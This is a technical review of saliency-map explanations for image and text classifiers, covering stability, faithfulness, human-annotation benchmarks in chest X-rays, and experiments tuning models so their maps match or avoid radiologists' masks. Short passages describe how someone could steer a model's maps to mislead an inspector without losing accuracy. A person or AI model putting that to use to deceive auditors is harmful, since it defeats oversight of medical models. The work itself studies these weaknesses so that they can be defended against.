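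*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba et al., 2025) defines the explanation gap as the difference between the gradients of the original and the copy. It estimates the gap as the drop in a score that is higher when a map has more fine detail. For a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, SmoothGrad lowered this score from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The gap was 0.097 for Grad-CAM and only 0.007 for Integrated Gradients.

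When the same architecture was trained with softplus from the start, the plain gradient scored 0.202, and its maps were smoother than SmoothGrad's for the ReLU network. The gap was zero by definition, because these maps show the model's plain gradient, which the measure treats as the correct answer. A small estimated gap does not prove that two maps match, since different maps can be equally speckled.

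### Training a smoother model

Changing the model itself avoids the altered copy, but costs a new training run. Dombrowski and colleagues tested three such changes in 2020 on CIFAR-10:

- Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training, which lowers the norms in the bound.
- Softplus activations replace ReLU in the model itself.
- A Hessian penalty adds the squared norm of the Hessian to the training loss. The program estimates the norm with random vectors, so it does not need a backward pass for every pixel.

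To measure stability, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the pixel range and correlated the maps before and after:

| Explainer | Ordinary network | All three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Mild versions of these methods reduce accuracy little, if at all. Moderate weight decay raised it, and softplus with $\beta$ of 5 or 10 left it about the same, at up to 88 percent. Accuracy fell slightly with $\beta$ below 5, sharply under strong weight decay, and also under a heavy Hessian penalty. The robustness gains were measured against random noise, which is a much easier test than an alteration designed to change the explanation map.

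### Keeping the top features in place

A bound on the total change applies to all features equally, but most users look only at the few that rank highest. If no score can move by more than 0.03, two features whose scores differ by more than 0.06 will keep their order, but two that differ by 0.01 can easily swap. A low Hessian norm does not guarantee a stable ranking when the scores are close.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, use this observation in a training method called R2ET. It widens the gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest while also keeping the Hessian small:

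$$\min \; \mathcal{L} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k} \sum_{j > k} (a_i - a_j) + \lambda_2 \|H\|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss, the features are numbered from the highest score to the lowest, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two additions. Chen and colleagues then altered inputs specifically to push features out of the top $k$, and measured what percentage stayed in:

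| Dataset | Ordinary training | Softplus | Hessian penalty | R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| Bank marketing | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| ADHD (brain networks) | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 71.6 |

No method did best on every dataset. R2ET did best on the brain networks, where the model compares patterns of connections between brain regions. On MNIST, nearly all of the gain came from the Hessian penalty. On the bank data, R2ET did worse than ordinary training, but a version without the Hessian term kept 100 percent of the top features. Chen and colleagues find that the size of the gaps, relative to how much the scores can move, predicts stability better than the Hessian norm.

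The loss of accuracy also varied. On the brain networks, the AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect classification) fell from 0.77 to 0.72, a considerable loss for a medical model that was not very accurate to begin with. On MNIST, the best versions lost less than 2 percent.

Measured stability also depends on what the alterations are designed to change. The ordinary brain-network model kept 45.5 percent of its top features when the alterations aimed to change the ranking, but 81 percent when they aimed for a large overall change in the scores. A developer who ran only the second test would greatly overestimate how stable the explanations are.

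### When stability and faithfulness conflict

An explainer that returns the same scores for every input is perfectly stable and useless. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore measure stability together with a form of faithfulness. Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a small distance of the input. Infidelity is the error a user makes if she predicts the effect of larger changes $I$ from the scores $a$:

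$$\mathbb{E}_I \Big[ \big( I \cdot a - [f(x) - f(x - I)] \big)^2 \Big]$$

Take $\max(x_1, x_2)$ again, and let $I$ raise or lower one feature by 0.5:

| Explainer | Scores at $(1.00, 0.99)$ | Scores at $(0.99, 1.00)$ | Infidelity at either point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Always 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.06 |

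Smoothing makes the explanation more stable and halves the error, because the gradient describes only the piece that contains the input, and a change of 0.5 can move the input off that piece. The constant explainer does as well as SmoothGrad at these two points. At $(3, 1)$, where only $x_1$ matters, the gradient and SmoothGrad both have an infidelity of 0, but the constant explainer still has an infidelity of 0.06.

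Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing lowers infidelity when the explanation varies much more than the model's output does. On MNIST, SmoothGrad cut the gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, where they multiplied the scores by the input, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. So moderate smoothing need not make an explanation less faithful if the user wants to know about changes larger than the noise.

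Lowering an explanation's infidelity did not always help people tell what a network relied on. Yeh and colleagues trained one network to recognise birds and frogs from the picture and another to recognise them from a caption beside it, then asked 16 people which of the two each network used. SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but the share of correct answers rose only from 47 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. With an explanation built to minimise infidelity, 88 percent of answers were correct. The study is small, but the large difference suggests that users may not notice a modest improvement in infidelity.

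Researchers still disagree about how stability relates to faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) partly supports this, as its smoothing method slightly lowered ordinary faithfulness scores for some explainers but clearly raised scores that also account for noise. Guided Backpropagation is a counterexample. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its maps were far more stable than the plain gradient's (0.78 against 0.32), yet its maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights. Ignoring part of the model can make an explainer more stable because fewer of the model's responses to an input change affect the explanation.

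Part of the disagreement is about which inputs should get similar explanations. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes stability under small perturbations its first axiom. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) restricts the test to perturbed inputs that resemble the real data. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects to definitions based only on small input changes and proposes a measure based on similar outputs. Neither restriction resolves the case of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, where two nearby inputs on opposite sides of $x_1 = x_2$ could both be real and have identical outputs, but their correct gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

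Some changes to an image should change its explanation in a predictable way. Rotating a photograph, for example, should rotate the explanation map with it. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains the model itself to meet this condition, so that it relies on the same part of an object before and after the transformation. Most constant maps fail the condition because they stay fixed when the object moves, but a completely uniform map would still pass.

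## Human annotation as a standard for explanations

Researchers, especially in medicine, often judge an explanation by its human alignment, which is how closely it matches the regions or words that people marked. They do this because the annotations are a fixed reference that doesn't depend on any explainer. But a low alignment score can have several causes.

### Overlap scores

The hit rate considers only the highest-scoring pixel of each saliency map. An image counts as a hit if this pixel lies inside the mask, and the hit rate is the share of images that are hits. Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole regions. A program applies a threshold to the heatmap to get a highlighted region $H$ and compares it with the mask $M$:

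$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

An IoU of 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical regions. (Mass and rank accuracy need no separate threshold.)

For text, precision is the share of highlighted words that an annotator marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the explanation highlighted. If an annotator marks 5 words, the explanation highlights 8, and 4 words are in both sets, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8, and IoU is 4/9, or 0.44.

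An explanation can score well without depending on the model. If a mask covers 30 percent of the image, a random pixel falls inside it 30 percent of the time. The heart is in roughly the same place in every frontal chest X-ray, so a fixed map that highlights that area would score well for an enlarged heart.

### The chest X-ray benchmark

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven explainers, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP, on networks that detect ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew masks of the findings. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and picked the most representative point for each, which showed how well one expert matches another. The comparison covered only X-rays where the model had detected the finding correctly, so classification errors did not count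 against the explainers.

Grad-CAM with a network called DenseNet121 generally did best. The July 2022 version of the preprint compares this pipeline with the second group of radiologists:

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap to the radiologists | 26.6% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Findings on which the pipeline was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 of 10 | None |
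| Gap for lung lesions, the largest | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |

Accurate classification did not guarantee that the map matched the human annotation. The model detected support devices, such as tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map fell on the device in only 36 percent of cases. The maps were worst for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Overlap tended to be better when the model was more confident, but the rank correlation over all findings was only 0.285, too weak to use confidence to establish that a single map is reliable.

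The radiologists did not match each other perfectly either. Their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. The pipeline's IoU for consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, was 56 percent higher than theirs. This gap probably reflects how hard it is to agree on a consolidation's edges, since the pipeline had no significant advantage in hit rate for any finding.

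Saporta and colleagues concluded that saliency methods are not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions. They also argued against using the maps to judge whether a model relies on the right part of the image, because a poor match with human annotations can come from a bad model, a bad explainer, or both. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* says the study quantified the validity of the saliency methods. That is too strong if validity means faithfulness, because the scores measure how well a model and an explainer together locate disease.

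### Why a map and a mask can disagree

Saporta and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from the explainer, because Grad-CAM's map is coarse. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of the 14 by 14 map is about 143 pixels across. If the map highlights exactly one cell, a square lesion 70 pixels wide inside it gets an IoU of only $70^2/143^2$, or 0.24.

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, show how much the score depends on the explainer. They compared saliency maps for 195 ImageNet classifiers with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The models' average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with the plain gradient and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they applied only to the 150 models with convolutional layers. Grad-CAM's smooth blobs fill a box better than the gradient's scattered pixels do, so its higher scores do not show that it is more faithful.

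The model may also rely on something other than what the experts marked. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, tested this without an explainer. They blurred 720 breast X-ray exams at nine levels, including no blur, and collected diagnoses from ten radiologists and five networks. For soft tissue lesions, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less accurate. The networks were evidently using fine detail that the radiologists ignored.

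To locate this detail, seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. Blurring only the area outside the marks hurt the networks' performance on soft tissue lesions about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring only the area inside them had a smaller effect. A faithful saliency map of these networks should therefore put much of its weight outside the marks, which would give it a poor overlap score.

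The evidence is limited because the exams included only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, and the area outside the marks is usually larger than the area inside, which may account for some of the difference. Networks trained on blurred images separated malignant from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images, so the task did not require the fine detail that the original networks relied on. For microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits), blurring worsened the performance of both radiologists and networks, so Makino and colleagues could not conclude that the two use different features.

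Finally, the annotation may leave out useful evidence. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested whether the words that people marked are enough for a model to reach its prediction. If $p(\hat y \mid x)$ is the probability of the predicted class for the full text and $p(\hat y \mid x_M)$ is its probability when the model gets only the marked words, then

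$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_M)\big)$$

A second measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in probability when the model gets everything except the marked words. Two of their examples show how annotators miss evidence:

- A model had to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator's marks left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005.
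- A Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotator marked only one. Sufficiency was 1.0 and comprehensiveness only 0.001, because the other attack was enough for the model. An explanation that highlighted both attacks would lose precision for being right.

Across six datasets, human annotations did not reliably score high on either comprehensiveness or sufficiency. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four model types tested, average comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5. In five of the six datasets, the annotations were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models.

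These scores don't always mean that the annotator was wrong. In another example, the marked words "sits" and "laying" show that two sentences contradict each other, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned to use this contrast. A few isolated words also differ from the texts the model was trained on, which is also a problem for deletion tests. On a reading comprehension dataset, sufficiency was 0.85, yet RoBERTa answered more questions correctly from the marked sentences alone than from the full text. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers should not simply treat human marks as a gold standard.

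### Using annotations to find spurious cues

A mismatch between an explanation and human annotation can still help a developer see where to look for a problem. Bang and colleagues added a coloured square to the corner of each MNIST image. They trained one network on images where the colour revealed the digit and another on images where the colour was random. Both networks were at least 98 percent accurate on test images where the colour revealed the digit. But the highest-valued pixel in the gradient map was on the digit in only 5 percent of images for the first network, compared with 70 percent for the second. When the colours were random, the first network's accuracy fell to 46 percent.

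The overlap score showed that something was wrong without anyone first having to suspect the colour. It also covers a whole dataset, whereas a person can inspect only a few maps. *ExSum* shows how a few cases can mislead. In its example, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48 for a sentiment classifier, but only 3.1 percent of words at least as positive as "memorable" scored that high.

A low score does not prove that a model uses a spurious cue. Bang and colleagues trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs where black-haired people smiled far more often than blond people. The hottest point of its heatmap was never on the mouth, and its accuracy fell from 94 to 66 percent on a balanced test set. However, one of three networks trained on balanced data almost never had its hottest point on the mouth either. It focused on the nose and was 92 percent accurate. The balanced test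 set distinguished this network from the biased one, which the mouth mask alone could not do.

Human alignment also makes explanations easier to understand. *ExSum* argues that this is a virtue in its own right, though it does not make an explanation correct. People can learn from an explanation that contradicts their expectations. In a sentiment classifier, more than a third of words such as "the" and "of" had SHAP scores outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05, although most people would assume that these words hardly matter. This was partly because the classifier gave more negative predictions for ungrammatical sentences. An explainer that only highlighted the words people expect would have hidden this.

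### Training on annotations

Some developers use annotations to train the model, in the hope that it will learn to rely on the right features. The usual method adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \Phi(a, m)$$

Here $a$ is the model's feature attribution, $m$ is 1 for marked features and 0 for the rest, $\Phi$ measures how far apart $a$ and $m$ are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

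Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, examined whether this helps on new kinds of data. They trained language models on short film reviews, or on pairs of sentences where the model has to decide whether the first implies the second. In one of the better versions, the attribution was the gradient times the input and $\Phi$ was the mean absolute difference:

| Test data | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
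|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (same dataset) | 94.2 | 94.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 | 95.5 |
| Sentence pairs (same dataset) | 76.2 | 78.8 |
| Sentence pairs (new dataset) | 46.2 | 52.4 |

The reviews are scored by accuracy and the sentence pairs by F1, which combines precision and recall for each class. No version improved significantly on the dataset it was trained on, but many did on new ones. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the ordinary models' accuracy on long film reviews varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

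The choice of explainer also affects accuracy. When a separately trained component produced the attributions, one version's accuracy on long film reviews fell to 75 percent. Joshi and colleagues suspect that this component did worse because they had not trained it to be faithful. For sentiment, a general list of emotional words often worked about as well on new datasets as annotations of individual reviews, so much of the benefit may come from telling the model which kinds of words matter rather than from the individual annotations.

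Bang and colleagues found no correlation between an ImageNet model's overlap score and how well it adapted to CIFAR-100, another image dataset, from one example per class. This suggests that a high overlap score is not enough to predict performance on new data. They did not train any of these models on the boxes, so the result does not contradict *ER-TEST*.

### Whether the model's reasoning changes

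Better accuracy on new data suggests that the model has learned something different, but it does not show that the model now reasons as the annotators did. Joshi and colleagues ran a stricter test with contrast sets, which contain small edits that change a text's meaning. A model passes a case only if it gets the original and all its edited versions right. For film reviews, the penalty raised the pass rate from 74 to 81 percent. For sentence pairs, accuracy on the edited versions rose from 44 to 52 percent, but the pass rate rose only from 16.8 to 17.5 percent, so the model did not become much better at tracking the changes in meaning.

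The penalty acts on the explanation, and a model can satisfy it without giving up a spurious cue. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 if an X-ray contains a laterality marker and 0 if it does not, and the model computes

$$f(x_1) = 3x_1^2 - 2x_1^3$$

The output is 0 without the marker and 1 with it, so the prediction depends entirely on the marker. But the gradient is $6x_1 - 6x_1^2$, which is zero in both cases, so a penalty on gradients outside the mask would not detect this dependence. Removing the marker and running the model again would reveal it.

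Some designs tie the explanation more closely to the computation. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) used a film-review classifier that bases its prediction on a weighted sum of sentence representations. The weights also serve as the explanation, so training them on human annotations changes both the explanation and the input to the final prediction. The weights still don't show which words within a sentence the model uses.

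Accuracy rose from 88.5 to 90 percent, or three more reviews classified correctly out of 200. The effect on people's ratings of the explanations was clearer. For reviews that both models classified correctly, people preferred the sentences highlighted by the model trained on human marks in 43 percent of cases, preferred the other model's in 20 percent, and rated the two equal in the rest.

When both models were wrong, however, the model trained on human annotations tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong answer, while the other model more often highlighted evidence for the right one. Strout and colleagues consider the sample too small to be conclusive. If the pattern holds, training on annotations could make a model's mistakes more convincing, even when the explanation accurately shows which sentences the model relied on.

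## Tuning a model toward and away from human annotation

A penalty can move a model's saliency maps toward human annotations or away from them. Baniecki and colleagues tuned the same model in both directions and used the gap between the results to measure how much human alignment can vary. They tuned only the model and kept the explainer's formula and settings fixed, so any difference between the maps comes from the model's weights.

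In the chest X-ray benchmark of Saporta and colleagues, saliency maps matched radiologists' masks poorly. Baniecki and colleagues respond by arguing that such a benchmark scores a particular model combined with a particular explainer. A low score may mostly reflect a model that relies on parts of the image outside those masks. Earlier studies reviewed in *Unifying VXAI* had shown that small, deliberate changes to a model's weights can alter its explanations while barely changing its predictions.

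### The tuning losses

Let $M(x)$ be the annotation mask for image $x$, with 1 for pixels inside the marked region and 0 for the rest. The explainer produces a map for model $f$. A program sets the map's negative scores to zero and rescales it so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. With $E(f, x)$ as the rescaled map, the alignment loss over $n$ images that show the finding is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \big\| E(f, x) - M(x) \big\|^2$$

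To push the maps away, Baniecki and colleagues invert the mask:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \big\| E(f, x) - (1 - M(x)) \big\|^2$$

Minimising either loss alone could ruin the classifier, so they add it to cross-entropy, the usual loss for wrong or hesitant predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{misalign}}$$

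A weight of $\alpha = 1$ was enough to move the maps.

Suppose an image has four pixels and the mask covers the first two, so $M = (1, 1, 0, 0)$. If the model tuned toward the mask has the map $(1, 0.6, 0.4, 0)$, the map's squared distance from the mask is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$. If the model tuned away from the mask has the map $(0.2, 0, 1, 0.8)$, the map's squared distance from the inverted mask $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ is 0.08.

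The inverted mask is 1 everywhere outside the finding, even beyond the lungs. In one extreme case, the tuned map of a vision transformer spread over most of the image. A radiologist would probably distrust such a map, so someone who wanted to deceive her would choose a more believable target, such as a spot in the other lung. These experiments do not test how well that would work.

### Mass accuracy, rank accuracy and the alignment range

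Baniecki and colleagues score each map against the mask in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask:

$$D_{\text{mass}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} E_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

Rank accuracy ignores the size of the scores. If the mask has $k$ pixels, it is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask:

$$D_{\text{rank}} = \frac{|\{\text{top } k \text{ pixels}\} \cap M|}{k}$$

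In the example, the aligned map has a mass accuracy of $1.6/2 = 0.8$. Its two highest-valued pixels are both in the mask, so its rank accuracy is 1. The misaligned map has a mass accuracy of $0.2/2 = 0.1$ and a rank accuracy of 0.

The alignment range, $R$, is the average difference between the two tuned versions of the model, with $D$ standing for either measure:

$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \Big[ D\big(E(f_{\text{align}}, x), M(x)\big) - D\big(E(f_{\text{misalign}}, x), M(x)\big) \Big]$$

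The four-pixel image adds 0.7 to the average for mass accuracy and 1 to the average for rank accuracy. A larger $R$ means a less robust pipeline. $R$ can be negative if the model tuned toward the masks matches them less well than the model tuned away from them.

A small $R$ is desirable only if the explainer depends on the model. An edge detector draws the same map for any two models, so its $R$ is exactly zero and, by this measure alone, it would be the most robust explainer.

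### Grad-CAM maps of two chest findings

Baniecki and colleagues first demonstrated the method on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with Grad-CAM as the explainer. They tuned it for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest). They reported the AUC and the hit rate before and after tuning:

| Finding | Version | AUC | Hit rate |
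|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Before tuning | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Tuned toward the masks | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Tuned away | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Before tuning | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Tuned toward the masks | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Tuned away | 0.87 | 0.00 |

A hospital would have no reason to prefer either tuned model based on AUC. But in a benchmark of their explanation maps, one model would score well on alignment with human annotation and the other very poorly, even though the same explainer produced both sets of maps.

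The AUC for enlarged cardiomediastinum rose by 0.04 whether tuning moved the maps toward or away from the human annotations, probably because both versions received extra training on images with expert labels. Tuning a third version on the same images with cross-entropy alone would have separated this effect from that of the masks.

The starting hit rate of 0.11 is low. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports a hit rate of 0.54 over 827 annotated findings, using the same architecture and explainer on X-rays from the same source. That figure pools several diseases with very different hit rates, so it is only a rough comparison for atelectasis. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that their untuned results also differ from the original benchmark's, and suspect differences in training and in how the explanations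 were computed. The rise from 0.11 to 0.58 may therefore be partly due to an unusual starting model. The gap between 0.58 and 0.03 is less affected because it compares the two tuned models directly.

### The main experiment

The main experiment covers DenseNet-201, a larger convolutional network, and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin-ViT. Baniecki and colleagues trained each on about 219,000 chest X-rays, once from random weights and once from weights pre-trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical images. To explain the models, they used the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP. They left out Grad-CAM because it is specific to convolutional networks.

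This makes 24 pipelines. The researchers tuned each one both toward and away from the radiologists' masks, for one finding at a time, with 25 passes through 668 annotated images. They then calculated $R$ on 234 other annotated images and averaged it over nine findings. The table lists AUROC, which is the AUC averaged over findings, first for the model tuned toward the masks and then for the model tuned away from them. It lists $R$ first for mass accuracy and then for rank accuracy.

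| Model | Explainer | AUROC, random start | $R$, random start | AUROC, pre-trained | $R$, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Gradient | 0.723 / 0.730 | 0.049 / 0.058 | 0.802 / 0.762 | 0.033 / 0.026 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.759 / 0.605 | 0.014 / 0.012 | 0.749 / 0.732 | 0.018 / 0.010 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.646 / 0.616 | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.793 / 0.680 | 0.060 / 0.046 |
| | LRP | 0.707 / 0.762 | 0.002 / 0.005 | 0.764 / 0.735 | −0.002 / −0.003 |
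| ViT | Gradient | 0.722 / 0.681 | 0.046 / 0.040 | 0.686 / 0.690 | 0.080 / 0.059 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.742 / 0.679 | 0.062 / 0.045 | 0.679 / 0.713 | 0.098 / 0.086 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.744 / 0.663 | 0.069 / 0.064 | 0.677 / 0.675 | 0.096 / 0.082 |
| | LRP | 0.600 / 0.503 | 0.013 / 0.010 | 0.611 / 0.490 | 0.005 / 0.002 |
| Swin-ViT | Gradient | 0.713 / 0.744 | 0.035 / 0.028 | 0.705 / 0.756 | 0.069 / 0.050 |
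| | Integrated Gradients | 0.741 / 0.734 | 0.157 / 0.183 | 0.728 / 0.701 | 0.118 / 0.100 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.724 / 0.723 | 0.174 / 0.243 | 0.748 / 0.704 | 0.094 / 0.101 |
| | LRP | 0.778 / 0.752 | No result | 0.719 / 0.697 | −0.005 / −0.001 |

Swin-ViT, trained from random weights and explained with SmoothGrad, has the largest $R$. Its two versions have almost the same AUROC, but the share of attribution inside the masks differs between them by 17 percentage points on average. Baniecki and colleagues point out that such a case should worry users, since they cannot detect the difference from the model's performance.

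Excluding LRP, $R$ for mass accuracy was below 0.1 in 15 of 18 pipelines, much smaller than the 0.55 gap in the hit rate for atelectasis. The gap may be larger because the hit rate depends on a single pixel, which can cross the edge of a mask while the rest of the map hardly changes. Grad-CAM may also be easier to steer than the other explainers. The experiments cannot separate these possibilities because they include no $R$ for Grad-CAM.

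An average $R$ of 0.1 could mean either that every map moved a little or that one map in ten moved completely. The scores for ViT with SmoothGrad formed two separate clusters, so their average describes few individual images well.

### Equal AUROC and equal predictions

Two models can have the same AUROC but rank patients differently. Suppose patients A and B are ill and C and D are healthy. One model ranks their risk, from highest to lowest, as A, C, B, D, and another as B, C, A, D. Each ranks the ill patient above the healthy one in three of the four ill-healthy pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75, but they differ on whether A or B is the more urgent case. Baniecki and colleagues do not report how often their two versions agree on individual images, so part of the change in the maps may accompany a change in predictions.

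Even the AUROC differed between the two versions by more than 0.02 in 12 of the 18 pipelines without LRP. For DenseNet with Integrated Gradients, the values were 0.759 and 0.605, too far apart to treat the two models as interchangeable.

Two tuned models can also have similar AUROCs because both got worse. The pre-trained ViT had an AUROC of 0.749 before tuning, and both of its SmoothGrad versions ended at about 0.676. The before-and-after figures may come from different images, so the size of this loss is uncertain. A developer who wanted to disguise a model's maps unnoticed would have to avoid such a loss.

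### Architectures, explainers and pre-training

Baniecki and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the differences for individual images to find out what makes a pipeline robust. In the regression, the difference in mass accuracy was 0.031 higher for ViT and 0.058 higher for Swin-ViT than for DenseNet. It was 0.026 higher for Integrated Gradients and 0.038 higher for SmoothGrad than for the plain gradient. They conclude that vision transformers and SmoothGrad are less robust on average.

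For mass accuracy, each transformer had a larger $R$ than DenseNet in five of six comparisons that used the same explainer and the same kind of starting weights. The result for explainers depends more on the architecture. On DenseNet, Integrated Gradients had a smaller $R$ than the plain gradient, although the regression estimate is larger for Integrated Gradients.

SmoothGrad's explanations were among the most stable when researchers added noise to images, but also among the easiest to alter by changing the model. These results are compatible because SmoothGrad's averaging, which protects against small input changes, may also give the tuning program a steadier signal.

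Baniecki and colleagues also conclude that pre-training on RadImageNet makes pipelines more robust. The effect was highly significant for rank accuracy (−0.019, p = 1.6 × 10⁻²⁶), but not for mass accuracy (−0.003, p = 0.15). The conclusion looks weaker still in the table. Among pipelines without LRP, nine pairs differ only in pre-training. $R$ for rank accuracy rose with pre-training in five of them and fell in four. Most of the average decrease comes from Swin-ViT with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Without those two pairs, the average $R$ for rank accuracy rises from 0.041 to 0.051.

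The p-value can be this small because the regression counts every image as a separate observation. It shows that the difference between these particular networks is unlikely to be an accident of which images were tested. Baniecki and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so the p-value doesn't show whether other networks would behave the same way. Retraining alone can change which features a network uses, so small differences in the table, such as 0.094 against 0.096, are not evidence of a real difference between pipelines. Training each pipeline with several seeds would show whether the larger differences are reliable.

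The amount of data also varies widely among the nine findings. Enlarged cardiomediastinum, which showed the largest differences between the two ViT versions, had 298 positive images for tuning and 109 for testing. Pneumothorax (air around the lung) had 10 for tuning and 8 for testing, and lung lesions had 14 and 1. The experiment therefore gives little information about lung lesions, where the benchmark's maps were furthest from the radiologists' masks.

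### What the alignment range bounds

$R$ is the range that one tuning procedure found, and the full range may be wider. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that a hospital would accept, such as all those with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best. Let $\bar{D}(f)$ be the average mass or rank accuracy of the maps for model $f$. The full range is

$$R^* = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \bar{D}(f) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \bar{D}(f)$$

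If both tuned models belong to $\mathcal{F}$, then $R \le R^*$. A large $R$ then proves that acceptable models can have very different maps, but a small $R$ doesn't rule this out, because a better search might find models whose maps differ more. If one of the tuned models is too inaccurate to be acceptable, the range among acceptable models could be smaller than $R$.

The attainable range is probably wider than the one in the table. The tuning was short and used few images, and its loss compares maps with masks pixel by pixel, which is not quite what mass and rank accuracy measure. Baniecki and colleagues also measured $R$ on new images. Someone who wanted to control the maps of particular images, such as those an inspector will see, could tune on exactly those images.

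LRP's small $R$ values are misleading as evidence of robustness, because the tuning meant to move its maps did not succeed. The values are all close to zero, and the regression gives LRP the most favourable coefficient of the four explainers. But Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that the tuning worked poorly for LRP, and for one Swin-ViT it did not converge at all. The pre-trained ViT tuned away from the masks ended with an AUROC of 0.490, no better than guessing.

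Other researchers have managed to tune LRP maps. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) trained chest X-ray classifiers with a penalty on LRP scores outside the lungs. In a follow-up, *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) applied the approach to DenseNet and ResNet networks. Neither study tuned the maps away from the lungs, so neither gives an $R$ for LRP. However, the near-zero values for DenseNet are evidently not a property of the explainer.

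An upper limit on $R^*$ would have to hold for every acceptable model. Tuning only produces individual examples, so it cannot establish such a limit, however long it runs.

### Whether the reasoning changed or only the map

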